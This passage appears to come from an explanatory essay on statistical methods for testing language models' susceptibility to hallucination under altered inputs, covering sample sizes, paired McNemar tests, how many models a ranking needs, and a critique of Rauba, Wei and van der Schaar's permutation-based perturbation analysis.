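With rates of 1% and 2%, the tester would expect only 23 hallucinations from one model and 46 from the other. If an alteration raised both rates tenfold, 200 items would be enough. This is a good reason to alter inputs, but only if the alteration roughly preserves the ratio between the models' rates. If it raised both rates to 20%, the tester would see many more hallucinations but couldn't tell from them which model is worse.

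These numbers also hold only if the items are independent. Recordings of the same speaker often succeed or fail together, so each one adds less information than a recording of someone new. With $m$ recordings per speaker and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the tester needs $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many recordings. With 20 recordings per speaker, a correlation of only 0.05 nearly doubles the requirement, from about 2,300 to 4,500.

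### Testing two models on the same items

Giving both models the same altered items is more efficient, because differences in difficulty affect both equally. McNemar's test is designed for such pairs. It ignores items on which both models hallucinate or neither does, since these can't show which one is worse. If $f_A$ items cause a hallucination only in Model A and $f_B$ only in Model B, the test statistic is

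$$\chi^2 = \frac{(f_A - f_B)^2}{f_A + f_B}$$

With 30 failures unique to A and 12 unique to B, the statistic is $18^2/42$, or 7.7, which gives a p-value of about 0.006. An exact calculation, which treats each of the 42 items as a coin toss, gives 0.008. Two equally susceptible models would rarely produce a split this uneven.

If the test had 1,000 items and both models hallucinated on another 20 of them, their rates would be 5.0% and 3.2%. Treating the results as two unrelated samples would give a p-value of about 0.04, which is much weaker evidence than a paired test would give on the same outputs.

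The p-value is valid only if the tester chose the pair beforehand. Someone who compares ten models has 45 pairs to choose from, and the simplest correction (Bonferroni's) divides the 5% threshold by 45, to 0.0011. The split of 30 to 12 would then no longer be significant.

Even a valid result shows only that this copy of A hallucinates more than this copy of B on this kind of altered item. It doesn't show that A's training data or design is responsible, because retraining either model might change the result.

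### How many models a ranking needs

The strength of the evidence that a probe ranks models correctly depends mainly on how many models are tested. Four models can be put in $4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1 = 24$ orders, so a probe that ranked them at random would get the whole order right 4.2% of the time. More recordings per model would make each score more precise but wouldn't change that probability.

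| Number of models | Possible orders | Chance of a perfect ranking | Chance of a ranking with at most one neighbouring pair swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 16.7% | 50% |
| 4 | 24 | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.8% | 4.2% |
| 6 | 720 | 0.1% | 0.8% |

A perfect ranking of three models is weak evidence that the probe works. With four models, the ranking must be perfect to count as good evidence, and researchers need at least five before a ranking with one small error is unlikely to be luck. The models should also be reasonably independent, which six versions of Whisper, for example, are not.

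The same reasoning applies to groups of training runs. With one faulty and one handicapped model, the faulty one would get the worse score by chance half the time, however many recordings the researcher used. With three of each, there are 20 ways to choose which three get the worst scores, so the three faulty models would get them by chance 5% of the time. With five of each, there are 252 ways, and the chance falls to 0.4%.

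### Separating a shift from ordinary variation

Language models usually give different answers when asked the same question twice, so a single answer before and after an alteration reveals little. Distribution-based perturbation analysis compares whole samples of answers instead. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe four steps:

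1. Collect $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ to the altered one.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding that represents its meaning, and compute cosine similarities. One set of similarities, $P_0$, compares the original answers with each other. The other, $P_1$, compares original answers with answers to the altered prompt.
3. Measure how different the two sets are, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $M$ for the average of the two distributions,

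$$\text{JSD}(P_0, P_1) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P_1 \,\|\, M)$$

4. Mix all $2k$ answers, split them at random into two groups and recompute the divergence. Repeat this $B$ times. If the divergence is at least as large as the original one in $c$ of the random splits, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}$$

If 19 of 999 random splits give a divergence at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 0.02. The random splits show how much the answers would seem to shift if the alteration had no effect. They reuse answers the tester already has, which takes much less computation than querying the model again.

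This would help with a problem in the translation study, where most of ChatGPT's failures on altered sentences disappeared when the researchers asked again. But testing many alterations requires more data. For 30 different words added to one prompt, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, so the tester needs about 600 random splits before a p-value can be that low. By Rauba and colleagues' approximation, the tester would also need about twice as many answers per prompt to keep the same power.

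One test of the method added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" to a medical question. The answers were expected to stay the same for four medical roles and to change for four other roles. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 together, none of the eight shifts in answers was significant for the medical roles, and five of the eight were significant for the others. For seven smaller models, 7 of 28 shifts were significant for the medical roles and 6 of 28 for the others.

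Rauba and colleagues conclude that the smaller models are less robust. But two of them, Phi-3-mini and MagicPrompt, showed no significant shift for any role, even the comedian. A model would get this result if it ignored the instruction, or if its answers varied so much that a real shift was hard to detect. A very consistent model has the opposite problem, because even a slight change of wording can stand out from its usual answers.

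The results also depend on the embedding model and on how the method measures the distance between $P_0$ and $P_1$. In one set of answers, none of the four medical roles caused a significant shift with the embedding model used for most of the experiments, but all four did with each of three other embedding models. Changing the distance measure had a similar effect, although the paper's summary describes the significance decisions as consistent. A tester therefore has to fix both choices on separate data, as with the noise level and the thresholds.

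The paper's second experiment comes closer to a susceptibility test because it includes changes that should affect the answer and others that should not. The prompts describe a patient and ask for advice on heart disease. Changing the patient's name should not affect the advice, but changing the cholesterol level enough to alter the patient's risk should. The researchers count how often each model's answers shift significantly after each kind of change. Phi-3 did best when they allowed a false positive rate of 1%, but Mistral-7B did best at 5%.

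None of these measurements uses correct answers, so a significant shift does not by itself show that the model hallucinated. After an alteration, a model may go from a wrong answer to a right one, add a sensible warning or switch to another language. It may also give the same harmful advice before and after the change, and the method would then detect no shift. Even in the experiment on heart disease, a model could respond to the right changes and still give bad advice every time.

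Using another model as the reference doesn't solve this. *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2024), an earlier version of the work, suggests comparing a model's answers with those of a reference such as GPT-4. In the later paper's comparison, only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly from GPT-4. But a model that repeats GPT-4's mistakes will give similar answers, while one that corrects them may not.

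The p-value can't serve as a susceptibility score either. With enough answers, even a trivial change in meaning becomes statistically significant, so a model may get a lower p-value only because the tester sampled it more often. The method is more useful as a first step, to find alterations whose effects exceed ordinary variation. People can then label the answers from before and after each alteration to see whether hallucinations increased or only the text changed. If 2 of 50 answers to the original prompt are hallucinations and 15 of 50 answers to the altered prompt are, the measured rate rose from 4% to 30%. To avoid missing models that hallucinate consistently, they should also label some answers to prompts where the method found no shift.
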